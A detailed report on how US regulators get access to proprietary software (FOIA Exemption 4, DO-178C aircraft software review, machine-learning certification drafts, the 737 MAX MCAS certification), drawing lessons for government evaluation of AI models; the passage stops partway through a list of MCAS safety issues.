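# Regulator access to proprietary software in aviation, medical devices and bank model risk management, and what it suggests for government evaluation of AI models

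## What a regulator can ask to see, and how the law keeps it secret

Regulator access to proprietary software is a government agency's ability to examine a program whose owner keeps its workings secret. American agencies have dealt with proprietary software for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft flown partly by software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that run on software, and bank supervisors examine the mathematical models banks use to measure risk. Governments that want to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar task, because the developers of the most capable models treat much of what goes into them as a trade secret.

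Suppose a company wants to sell a pump that reads a patient's blood sugar and calculates how much insulin to give. A regulator can test the pump in a laboratory for a month and see no error. The pump may still give an overdose when a sensor fails in the same second as a battery alarm, a combination no tester thought to try. Someone who read the program might find the fault. But the company spent years writing the program, and a rival with a copy could skip that work. Patients and journalists may also want to see what the regulator saw, to judge whether it did its job.

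### Kinds of evidence

"Access" can mean very different things depending on what the agency gets.

| Evidence | What it is | What a reviewer can learn from it | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The human-readable text of a program, from which engineers build the version that runs | How the program will behave in cases nobody tested | Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model |
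| Running program | The finished software, which a tester can operate without seeing inside | What it does with the inputs the tester chooses | API access |
| Design data | Requirements, specifications and drawings | What the maker intended, and whether the product matches it | Training records: the data, methods and decisions behind a model |
| Test results | Records of trials, including failures | How the product performed under the conditions of the test | Evaluation results |
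| Model documentation | A written account of a quantitative model's purpose, assumptions, data and limits | Whether the method suits the use | Training records, with the developer's own account of the model's abilities and limits |

Application programming interface (API) access means sending inputs to the developer's computers and receiving outputs, without holding the model's weights. This protects the weights from a careless or dishonest tester. But the developer controls which version of the model answers and can usually record the tester's inputs, which is awkward when a government's test questions are sensitive.

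Model weights are only loosely comparable to source code. An engineer can read source code line by line, but can learn little from reading billions of weights without running the model. A leak also has different consequences, because a thief with the insulin pump's code would still have to manufacture a pump and get it approved, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

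### Four ways of getting it

The simplest form of access is submission, in which the company sends the agency a file, usually because it cannot sell the product without approval. The agency then has a copy that it can consult years later and must guard for as long as it keeps it. Under access on request, the company keeps its records and produces them when the agency asks, so the agency sees only what it knows to ask for. In an on-site inspection, officials go to the company's premises, where they can read records and question engineers, but they may leave with only their notes.

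An agency can also rely on someone else's review. The reviewer may be a delegate, such as an engineer who is paid by the manufacturer but authorised by the agency to make findings on its behalf. The reviewer may also be a regulated customer. A bank that buys a model has to check it, and the supervisor examines the bank's check. Either arrangement spares the agency work that it may lack the expertise to do, but the agency then depends on the reviewer's skill, independence and access.

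The choice among these also determines what the public can later obtain. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 gives anyone a right to request federal agency records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study by private researchers were not agency records. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never used that right. An agency that reads material on site and takes no copies therefore holds less that could leak, but it also has fewer records for anyone to check afterwards.

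### Business secrets in government hands

Once an agency holds a company's papers, the main protection is Exemption 4, one of nine exceptions to the duty to disclose. It covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that the agency obtained from a "person", which includes a company.

"Trade secret" has a narrow meaning under the Act. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since 1983 limited the term to a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make goods and results from innovation or substantial effort. Courts have protected the blueprints of an aircraft first manufactured in 1935 and the compliance tests of an electrode catheter. But the D.C. Circuit refused the label to information about an airbag's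 features and performance, because it concerned the finished product and revealed nothing about how the airbag was made. On this reasoning, source code and weights look like trade secrets, and evaluation scores mostly do not. Scores would have to qualify as confidential commercial information instead.

Under *National Parks*, a 1974 ruling of the D.C. Circuit, information that a company had been obliged to hand over generally counted as confidential only if its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court discarded that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments every year. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* recounts that the department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers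 but withheld the sums. A trial court heard two days of evidence, found the predicted harm speculative and ordered release. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

The Court's words "at least" left open whether the government's assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* gives agencies a practical test. If the company does not keep the information private, the exemption fails. If it does, and the agency gave an express or implied assurance, the information is confidential. If the agency was silent, the company's own practice is enough. A company that keeps the information private normally loses protection only if the agency indicated, when the company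 submitted the information, that it would publish it. An agency that wants to publish safety findings later would do well to say so before the documents arrive.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices who dissented in part, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. In passages quoted in the Department of Justice's summary of *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, he objected that a company and an agency could now shut the public out just because both preferred secrecy, even though people use the Act to examine dealings between companies and agencies. The law professor Deepa Varadarajan argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) that the ruling defers too much to a firm's own habits of secrecy. She also describes how lower courts have since narrowed its effect.

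One route to disclosure is a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets an agency withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. A federal court in California treated that interest as privacy itself, so any release would harm it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) and required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The requester, a science writer seeking clinical study reports behind a disputed muscular dystrophy drug, still lost. The court upheld the FDA's redactions because the agency had described the likely commercial harm in reasonable detail. It added that the Act has no exception for disclosures that might serve public health.

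Other courts have examined the word "commercial" more closely. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit limited it to information that someone made to be bought and sold, or that describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The court found that statistics on the race and sex of contractors' employees met neither description, but it included records of the health and safety experience of products among its examples of commercial information. Rulings differ on documents about how a company polices itself. Varadarajan cites a 2021 ruling that training materials and internal analyses of misconduct were not commercial, while the Department of Justice's guide cites a 2018 ruling that a description of a compliance programme was. A court could therefore find an AI developer's account of its internal safety procedures either commercial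 or not.

An agency's own findings may not count as information "obtained from a person". In 1969 a federal court in New York held that the exemption did not cover data from hearing aid tests that the Veterans Administration had run with its own staff and equipment. If that reasoning applied to AI, the public might be able to obtain the scores from a government laboratory's tests of a model, even though the developer regarded them as secret. But that is a single old trial-court decision, which is weak support, and other rulings point the opposite way. The Ninth Circuit protected inspectors' observations of the weight, colour and sugar content of a company's raisins, and in a lawsuit over the 737 MAX airliner, the D.C. Circuit protected FAA comments that incorporated Boeing's information.

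### Notice, prosecution and compensation

Before an agency releases a company's papers, the company normally gets a chance to object. President Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12600 (Reagan Library, 1987) directs agencies to notify the submitter when they may have to disclose confidential commercial information, allow a reasonable time for objections, and explain in writing, before release, why they reject any. An agency need not give notice if it has already decided to withhold the information, if the information is public, or if some other law requires disclosure. The order creates no right that a company can enforce in court, but it requires agencies to write the procedure into regulations. The Department of Labor's entry, *Confidential commercial information* (eCFR, title last amended August 2026), still ties disclosure to the order. A company that loses its objection can sue to block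 the release, in a reverse FOIA suit. According to the Department of Justice, the court decides such a suit on the record the agency built during the notice process.

In the workforce statistics case, the Department of Labor released the reports of every contractor that did not object. It withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected, but the Ninth Circuit then upheld an order to disclose them.

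Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) points out that the prohibition on disclosure comes from a separate criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act. The Act, section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, makes it an offence for a federal officer or employee to disclose, without legal authority, information from official work that concerns a firm's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or finances. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the offender must be removed from their job. The Department of Justice has argued in a court brief that the offence includes unauthorised disclosure to another federal employee, which would affect any plan for agencies to share what they learn.

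The people the Act covers include private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a federal exchange scheme and agents in certain antitrust investigations, but it does not mention contractors in general. An agency that sends code to an outside laboratory therefore needs a contract or a more specific statute to bind the laboratory's staff. It is also unclear whether the Act still covers everything that Exemption 4 does. The D.C. Circuit used to treat the Act as at least as broad as the exemption, so an agency had to withhold anything the exemption allowed it to withhold. *Argus Leader* broadened the exemption, and there may now be some information that an agency can withhold but could also choose to publish.

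A company whose secret the government lawfully publishes may still have a claim for money. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had submitted health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to register pesticides. Congress had changed the secrecy rules twice in the meantime, and the Court decided the case by the date on which the company handed over each batch:

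- Before October 1972 the pesticide law contained no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it, and disclosure took nothing. The Trade Secrets Act did not amount to such a promise.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law expressly guaranteed secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data, or using them to assess a competitor's application, could be a taking that required compensation.
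- From October 1978 the law announced how the agency might use and disclose the data. Monsanto submitted them knowing the terms, in return for permission to sell, and had no claim.

Even for the middle period, the Court offered compensation but would not block the disclosure. Fair warning does not settle every case, either. In 2002 the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. Still, in both *Monsanto* and *Argus Leader* the Court gave great weight to what the government said when it received the information. An agency that casually promises secrecy to get cooperation may therefore have to pay compensation if it later discloses the information.

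### Seven questions

Agencies with similar duties have settled these matters in quite different ways, and seven questions bring out the differences:

1. What legal power does the agency use? It may have a statute, a condition of approval or a contract, or it may depend on the company's goodwill.
2. Which evidence does it get?
3. Where do the reviewers read it: in a government office, on the company's premises, or through a connection to the company's computers?
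4. Who reads it? An agency engineer, a hired laboratory and an employee of the manufacturer have different skills and different loyalties.
5. Who keeps copies, and for how long?
6. What secrecy rules apply to the readers and to the copies, beyond the general law?
7. What follows if the company refuses? An applicant for approval may be unable to sell its product, while a company that cooperates voluntarily may lose nothing by stopping.

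## How the FAA reviews airborne software under DO-178C

The FAA certifies aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as the computer scientist John Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. To get a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, a company designing a new airliner has to show that the software, like the wings and engines, meets the safety rules. Companies typically do this for software by following DO-178C, an industry standard titled *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*.

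RTCA, an American standards organisation, published the first version of DO-178 in 1982 and the current one, DO-178C, in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes the 2011 text as an update to the 1992 version, not a substantial revision, so the basic method is more than thirty years old.

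DO-178C has no legal force of its own. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (Advisory Circular 20-115D, 2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with the regulations. A company may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to follow all applicable parts of the circular.

### Software levels and tracing

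The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the harm a fault could do. Engineers assessing the safety of the whole system determine the worst effect that faulty software could have on the aircraft, which sets the software's level from A to E. The descriptions of harm below follow *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a guide to the current version. The last column gives one example of how the work increases with the severity of the harm.

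| Level | Worst effect of a fault | How far tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Each condition within a decision must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Every decision must go each way at least once |
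| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly with injuries | Every statement must run at least once |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, or extra work well within the crew's abilities | No such requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | The standard sets no objectives |

For each level from A to D, the standard lists objectives, suggests activities to meet them and describes the evidence the company should produce. The company may use a different activity if it can show that it has met the objective.

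Much of the evidence concerns the links from requirements through code to tests. Suppose the designers of a cockpit warning system decide that an alarm must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, which states what the program must do with the altitude and landing gear signals. A low-level requirement adds the detail needed to write the code, such as how often to read the altitude and what to do if the reading is missing. A programmer then writes the code. Testers choose test cases (gear up at 501 feet, gear up at 499 feet, gear up with a failed altimeter), write procedures for running them and record the results.

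The company must record the links between these items, called trace data, so that they can be followed in both directions. According to Pothon, the links from requirements to test cases help a reviewer see whether the tests cover every requirement, and the links from test cases to procedures and results show whether the company ran every test it planned. Someone who traces the code back to the requirements may find code that no requirement covers. If the software team adds a requirement that goes beyond what the system's designers specified, it must explain why and pass the addition to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

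Tracing lets an outsider review a program that is far too long to read, but it can only show that the software meets its requirements. If the designers had chosen 50 feet instead of 500, every link could be correct and the alarm would still sound too late. Holloway and Graydon set out the argument implicit in DO-178C step by step and found that it relies on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. A mistaken safety assessment can also put the software at too low a level, and the company then produces less evidence to review.

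### The power to inspect

The FAA's main power to inspect this material comes from section 21.33 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Inspection and tests*. In the eCFR text current to August 2026, the section requires each applicant to allow the FAA to make any inspection, and any flight or ground test, necessary to determine compliance. The rule dates from 1964 and does not mention software, but "any inspection" is broad enough to include reading code. The applicant must also carry out its own inspections and tests and, unless the FAA agrees otherwise, may not change a part between showing that it matches the design and presenting it to the FAA for test.

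An applicant that refused an inspection would be unlikely to get its certificate. The relevant rule is section 21.21, reproduced in a training paper from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations. A company is ordinarily entitled to a type certificate only if it submits the type design, test reports and computations needed to show compliance, and the FAA, after examining the design and completing the tests, finds that the product complies. The applicant therefore has to satisfy the FAA that its software is safe, and the FAA can withhold the certificate without proving that software it has not seen is dangerous.

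Similar duties apply once a company starts building the product. The *Inspections and tests* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who holds or applies for a production certificate to let the FAA inspect their technical data and witness tests, including at a supplier's facility. The Code places the same duty on makers of approved replacement parts.

### What the company sends and what it keeps

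The FAA could ask for almost everything a company produces while making airborne software, but it routinely receives very little. The FAA calls this material software life cycle data, and Advisory Circular 20-115D divides it into three tiers.

The first tier consists of the documents that the company sends to the FAA office handling its project. There are three main ones:

- The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification describes the software, its level and how the company intends to meet the standard. The company writes it early, so the FAA can object before the company has done most of the work.
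- The Software Configuration Index identifies the exact version of the software and of the files that make it up.
- The Software Accomplishment Summary comes at the end. In it the company reports how it met the plan, where it departed from it and which known problems remain.

In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise asks applicants to submit the documents listed in the same section of the standard.

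The second tier is the type design data, which define the approved product. Inspectors check each built copy against them. For software, these data include at least the requirements, design description, source code, executable program, configuration index and accomplishment summary, except at Level D, where they leave out the design description and source code.

Source code at Levels A to C is therefore part of the design that the FAA approves, but the FAA does not necessarily have a copy. Section 21.21 requires the applicant to submit the type design, although the circular calls for routine submission of only the first-tier documents. The code can stay in the company's own library, and the configuration index identifies the approved version.

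The third tier is the rest of the 22 kinds of data described in section 11 of DO-178C, including development plans, coding standards, test procedures, test results, problem reports, quality assurance records and trace data. The company must make any of these available when the FAA asks, along with any other data needed to show that it met the objectives. Section 11 also covers source code, so an FAA engineer can ask to see the code of a Level D program even though that code is not part of the type design.

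Because most of the material never leaves the company, the FAA depends on the company's archive. Before official tests, an FAA engineer is supposed to confirm that the company stores and retrieves its life cycle data as its approved plan describes. Keeping the material at the company also limits what the public can request. Code that the FAA has read on a company's premises but never copied is probably not an agency record under the reasoning of *Forsham*, so the FAA would not need Exemption 4 to withhold it.

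### How a review proceeds

FAA engineers and companies customarily divide the review into four stages of involvement. In the first, reviewers read the company's plans and standards, ideally before programmers have written much code. In the second, they examine the requirements, design and code, and trace some of the links between them. In the third, they check whether the test cases match the requirements, whether the test results are genuine, and what the company did about failures. In the fourth, after the software is finished, they examine the final version, the problems still open and the accomplishment summary.

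The FAA no longer prescribes a fixed sequence of reviews. *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), a change to an earlier edition of the FAA's internal instructions, deleted part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. Under the current edition, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), also called Order 8110.49A, the scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design, the company's experience and the availability of people to whom the FAA can delegate the work. Advisory Circular 20-115D also allows the FAA to choose not to take part in the liaison process that DO-178C describes. The company can then treat the objectives of that process as met once it has produced the required data.

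When the FAA does review a project, it relies mainly on sampling. Reviewers select a representative set of data and use it to judge everything the company has produced so far. In the landing gear example, a reviewer might trace the 500-foot requirement through the design and the code to the recorded test result. Reviewers can also check how much of the code the tests exercised, or read the records of the company's own quality inspectors.

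Sampling is much better at finding widespread mistakes than isolated ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 requirements and the company failed to test 100 of them properly. A reviewer who checks 20 requirements chosen at random has roughly an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the failures. If only one requirement is faulty, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Reviewers can improve these odds by concentrating on the most dangerous functions, but only if they know which functions those are.

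Reviewers may work at their own desks, at the applicant's site or at a supplier's. A desk review is often enough, but the FAA notes that a visit gives access to the software staff, the automated tools and the test equipment. On site, a reviewer can ask a programmer why a test that failed in March passed in April with no change to the code. The reviewers and the company should agree beforehand on practical details, including the scope, the agenda, the attendees and the data the company will make available. This helps them make good use of a short visit, but the company also learns much of what the reviewers intend to examine.

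The FAA then has to make sure that the software it reviewed is the software on the aircraft. It does this through two kinds of conformity inspection. A part conformity inspection takes place before an official test of the equipment. An FAA engineer confirms that the software version complies with its design and plans, and asks a manufacturing inspector to check that the company took the right files from its library, followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and set up the test as planned.

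An installation conformity inspection comes before an official ground or flight test of the whole aircraft. The inspector can watch the company load the software and confirm that it starts correctly. Alternatively, the inspector may rely on the manufacturer's records if they identify the software version and the equipment and show when and how the software was loaded. One common safeguard is a cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from the contents of a file. If the number calculated after loading differs from the expected one, the file has changed or the load has failed.

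### Designees and equipment suppliers

FAA employees do only part of this work. Federal law allows the agency to delegate it to designees, who are people or company units authorised to make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. Individual designees for engineering matters are called designated engineering representatives. Some are independent consultants, while others work for the manufacturer whose product they assess. A company can also obtain an organisation designation authorisation, which lets a unit of staff on its own payroll make findings under FAA-approved procedures.

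Designees with the right authority can carry out desk and on-site software reviews. A representative who is satisfied with a version of the software signs a statement of compliance, FAA Form 8110-3. The FAA engineer preparing for an official test can then accept this signature in place of an FAA review of that version.

This arrangement makes access to proprietary software much easier. A designee employed by the manufacturer can read the code every day, knows which colleagues wrote it and may hear about problems long before they are formally documented. The company also has little reason to fear a leak, because its secrets stay with its own employee. But the designee may have to report problems with a product that the employer wants to sell. Monitoring designees is one of the stated purposes of the FAA's own software reviews, and the 737 MAX accidents later showed how badly delegation could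 fail.

Aircraft makers also buy much of their equipment, including its software, from other companies. The FAA publishes technical standard orders, which set minimum performance standards for types of equipment such as electronic map displays. A supplier can obtain an authorisation in its own name to make equipment that meets one of these standards, in which case it sends its DO-178C documents directly to the FAA. The aircraft maker needs enough information to install the equipment safely, but the supplier can withhold its source code from the aircraft maker, which may also buy from the supplier's rivals.

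The authorisation covers only the equipment, so the aircraft maker still needs approval to install it. If a supplier has no authorisation, its software forms part of the aircraft maker's application, and FAA engineers may visit the supplier to review it.

### How much attention a project gets

Appendix A of Order 8110.49A contains worksheets for deciding how closely the FAA should follow a project. They are optional examples, and the FAA warns that some of the criteria will not suit every project. They are still a useful guide to what the agency considers a reason for more or less oversight.

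The simplest sheet uses only the software level. It assigns low FAA involvement to Level D, low or medium to Level C, and medium or high to Levels A and B. A second sheet scores the company, its software and its designees out of 212, with a higher score meaning less cause for concern. The third sheet combines that score with the software level. For Level B, a score below 80 means high involvement and a higher score means medium.

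The table shows a made-up Level B project before and after the company assigns stronger designees to it.

| Criteria | Maximum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience with software certification | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| Ability to develop software | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| Record with earlier software and projects | 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Simplicity and familiarity of the present system | 42 | 10 | 10 |
| Designees | 55 | 15 | 45 |
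| Total | 212 | 75 | 105 |
| FAA involvement | | High | Medium |

The new designees have each worked on more than ten DO-178 projects, while their predecessors had worked on fewer than five. That adds 10 points. They also score one step higher for independence, cooperation, relevant experience and having a lighter workload, and each of these adds 5 points. The FAA would now follow the software less closely, even though it is as complex and unfamiliar as before.

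The FAA has limited staff, so it is reasonable for the agency to spend less time where skilled people are already checking the work, but the sheet gives this consideration a great deal of weight. A Level B project with perfect marks for its designees needs only 25 of the other 157 points to reach 80. The scale for the designees' "authority, autonomy, and independence" is also strange. It runs from "None" through "Self-starter" to "Outgoing", but being outgoing may not make an employee more willing to contradict the boss.

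At Level A the same change would make no difference, because a score of 105 still calls for high involvement. A Level A project needs a score above 130 for medium involvement, and no score qualifies it for low. At Level D, involvement is low whatever the score. The order does not set a number of reviews for high, medium or low involvement, so two FAA offices could agree on "medium" and still examine quite different amounts of material.

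Both of the FAA's documents appear to be current. Order 8110.49A replaced the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) on 29 March 2018, and the commercial standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed the order as active in mid-2026. The FAA lists Advisory Circular 20-115D as active on its website. The FAA (2026) told RTCA in a June status report that it plans to issue a successor, Advisory Circular 20-115E, in connection with DO-395, a supplement to DO-178C on off-the-shelf and open-source software. Such software raises a further access problem because the applicant did not write it and may not have the development records that the FAA would normally ask to see.

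### Software that learns from data

Tracing works poorly for machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, explains why. A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that people cannot interpret, so a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that carries it out. Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise does not help either. Every input activates all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

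SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been developing a standard for such systems through a joint committee created in 2019. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee's August 2025 slides for the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describe its seventh draft. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

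Under the draft, an applicant would first define what the machine-learning part of the system has to do and how well. The applicant would then have to explain what data quality it required, how it collected and prepared the examples, and how it divided them into training, validation and test sets. It would document how it built and trained the model, and check both the data and the trained model against their requirements. Because developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on much smaller ones in the aircraft, the applicant would also have to show that the converted model performs as well as the original.

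The first edition would cover only a small part of machine learning. The model must learn from labelled examples before it enters service and must not change afterwards, and the system may be no more critical than Level C. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, will not be covered until a later edition. That alone would exclude most of the large language models that governments now want to evaluate.

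The FAA has reservations about the draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks it concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. In meetings with industry the FAA has listed six characteristics on which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, or how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data
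- behaviour, both within the conditions the model was designed for and outside them
- the expected error when the model makes predictions
- the level of statistical confidence in its outputs
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

A reviewer checking the development process needs the training records and probably some time with the engineers. A reviewer checking the six characteristics needs either results from the model as installed or the chance to test it, as well as enough knowledge of the data to judge whether it covers the right conditions.

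In the meantime, the FAA has dealt with machine learning case by case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, proposed using a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company and the FAA deliberately chose a Level D function, because the pilot decides whether to take the advice. Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network's design, its intended operating conditions, the training data and how the company collected them, the training process and the test results. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the FAA's usual instrument for novel questions. The issue paper applies to equipment under several technical standard orders. The FAA thus learned from the start how Collins had made the model, even though the source code of conventional Level D software is not part of the type design.

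## The Boeing 737 MAX: what the FAA could have seen and did not

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified half a century earlier. Boeing gave it larger engines to save fuel, and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. In some tight, fast turns the aircraft then tended to pitch its nose up, which could lead to a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

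MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

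Three investigations reconstructed what the FAA had known when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) after spending two weeks examining certification records that Boeing held. Democratic congressional staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records to prepare the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a timeline of the certification in 2020 and an audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in 2021.

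### How MCAS grew

MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. According to The SCSC Newsletter (2021), a safety engineering publication, Boeing relied on this limit when it rated the effects of a failure in normal flight as "Major", the middle of the FAA's five categories. For some manoeuvres outside normal flight, Boeing used the next more severe rating, "Hazardous".

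In flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled badly as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The limit on a single movement rose to about 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

These movements could also add up. According to a paper published by the Senate Commerce Committee, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. If the pilots only partly corrected one movement, the next began from where they had left the stabiliser.

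Boeing's assessment of the danger depended on how it expected pilots to behave. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so if a crew reacted within four seconds, as Boeing assumed, the stabiliser would move just over one degree. If the crew took ten seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing also assumed that pilots would completely undo each movement before the next one, so it treated repeated false activations as no worse than a single one. The four-second figure followed FAA guidance, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support that guidance. On the evidence then available, the pilots in the two crashes had not behaved as Boeing assumed.

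### Which documents reached the FAA

Boeing's engineers based their safety assessment of MCAS on Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the extension needed no new assessment. The international panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The inspector general, however, described a revised hazard assessment from 2016, which the panel either did not see or did not count as an analysis of the software.

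The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* quotes the 2020 timeline at length. Together with the House committee's findings, it shows that little of this information reached the people who needed it.

| Stage | What Boeing had | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic" | The House committee found no evidence that the four designees who knew of the test told the FAA |
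| June 2013 | A plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Brief presentations with few details |
| Revision C | A safety assessment, and a separate analysis that rated some sensor failures as potentially catastrophic but extremely unlikely | The safety assessment only |
| Revision D, March 2016 | The extension to low speeds | Flight-test pilots knew of it, but the engineer reviewing the safety assessment did not |
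| Later in 2016 | A revised hazard assessment, which rated a false activation as catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react | Nothing; Boeing did not submit it |

Hours after the managers approved the low-speed extension, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed thought MCAS was still the original, weaker version.

The hazard information Boeing did submit arrived only when the aircraft was ready for official flight tests, too late for the FAA to influence the design. It was also only a summary, and Boeing kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal documents called coordination sheets. Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The international panel concluded that an FAA engineer could not have learned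 from the submitted documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing's own unit of designees. It had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans in late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017. The safety documents for MCAS were among those the FAA first retained and later delegated. The engineer who recommended delegating them did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

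The FAA could legally ask for any of Boeing's documents, because its rules allow any inspection necessary to determine compliance. But its engineers had little reason to ask about a function that Boeing had described as a small addition. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports the inspector general's finding that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes were significant. The agency concentrated on features it considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear (The Nation Thailand, *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*).

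Staffing made the problem worse. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. The FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail itself until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that until then they had never seen a full picture of how the system worked.

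### Would reading the source code have helped?

An FAA engineer who read the MCAS code would probably have found that it did what Boeing had specified. The FAA's summary of its own review identifies seven safety issues:

- dependence on a single angle-of-attack sensor
- repeated commands after MCAS reset itself
- the distance MCAS could move the stabiliser
- the pilots' ability to recognise and respond to a fault
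- a missing warning that the two sensors disagreed
- other faults that could make the stabiliser run away
- maintenance procedures

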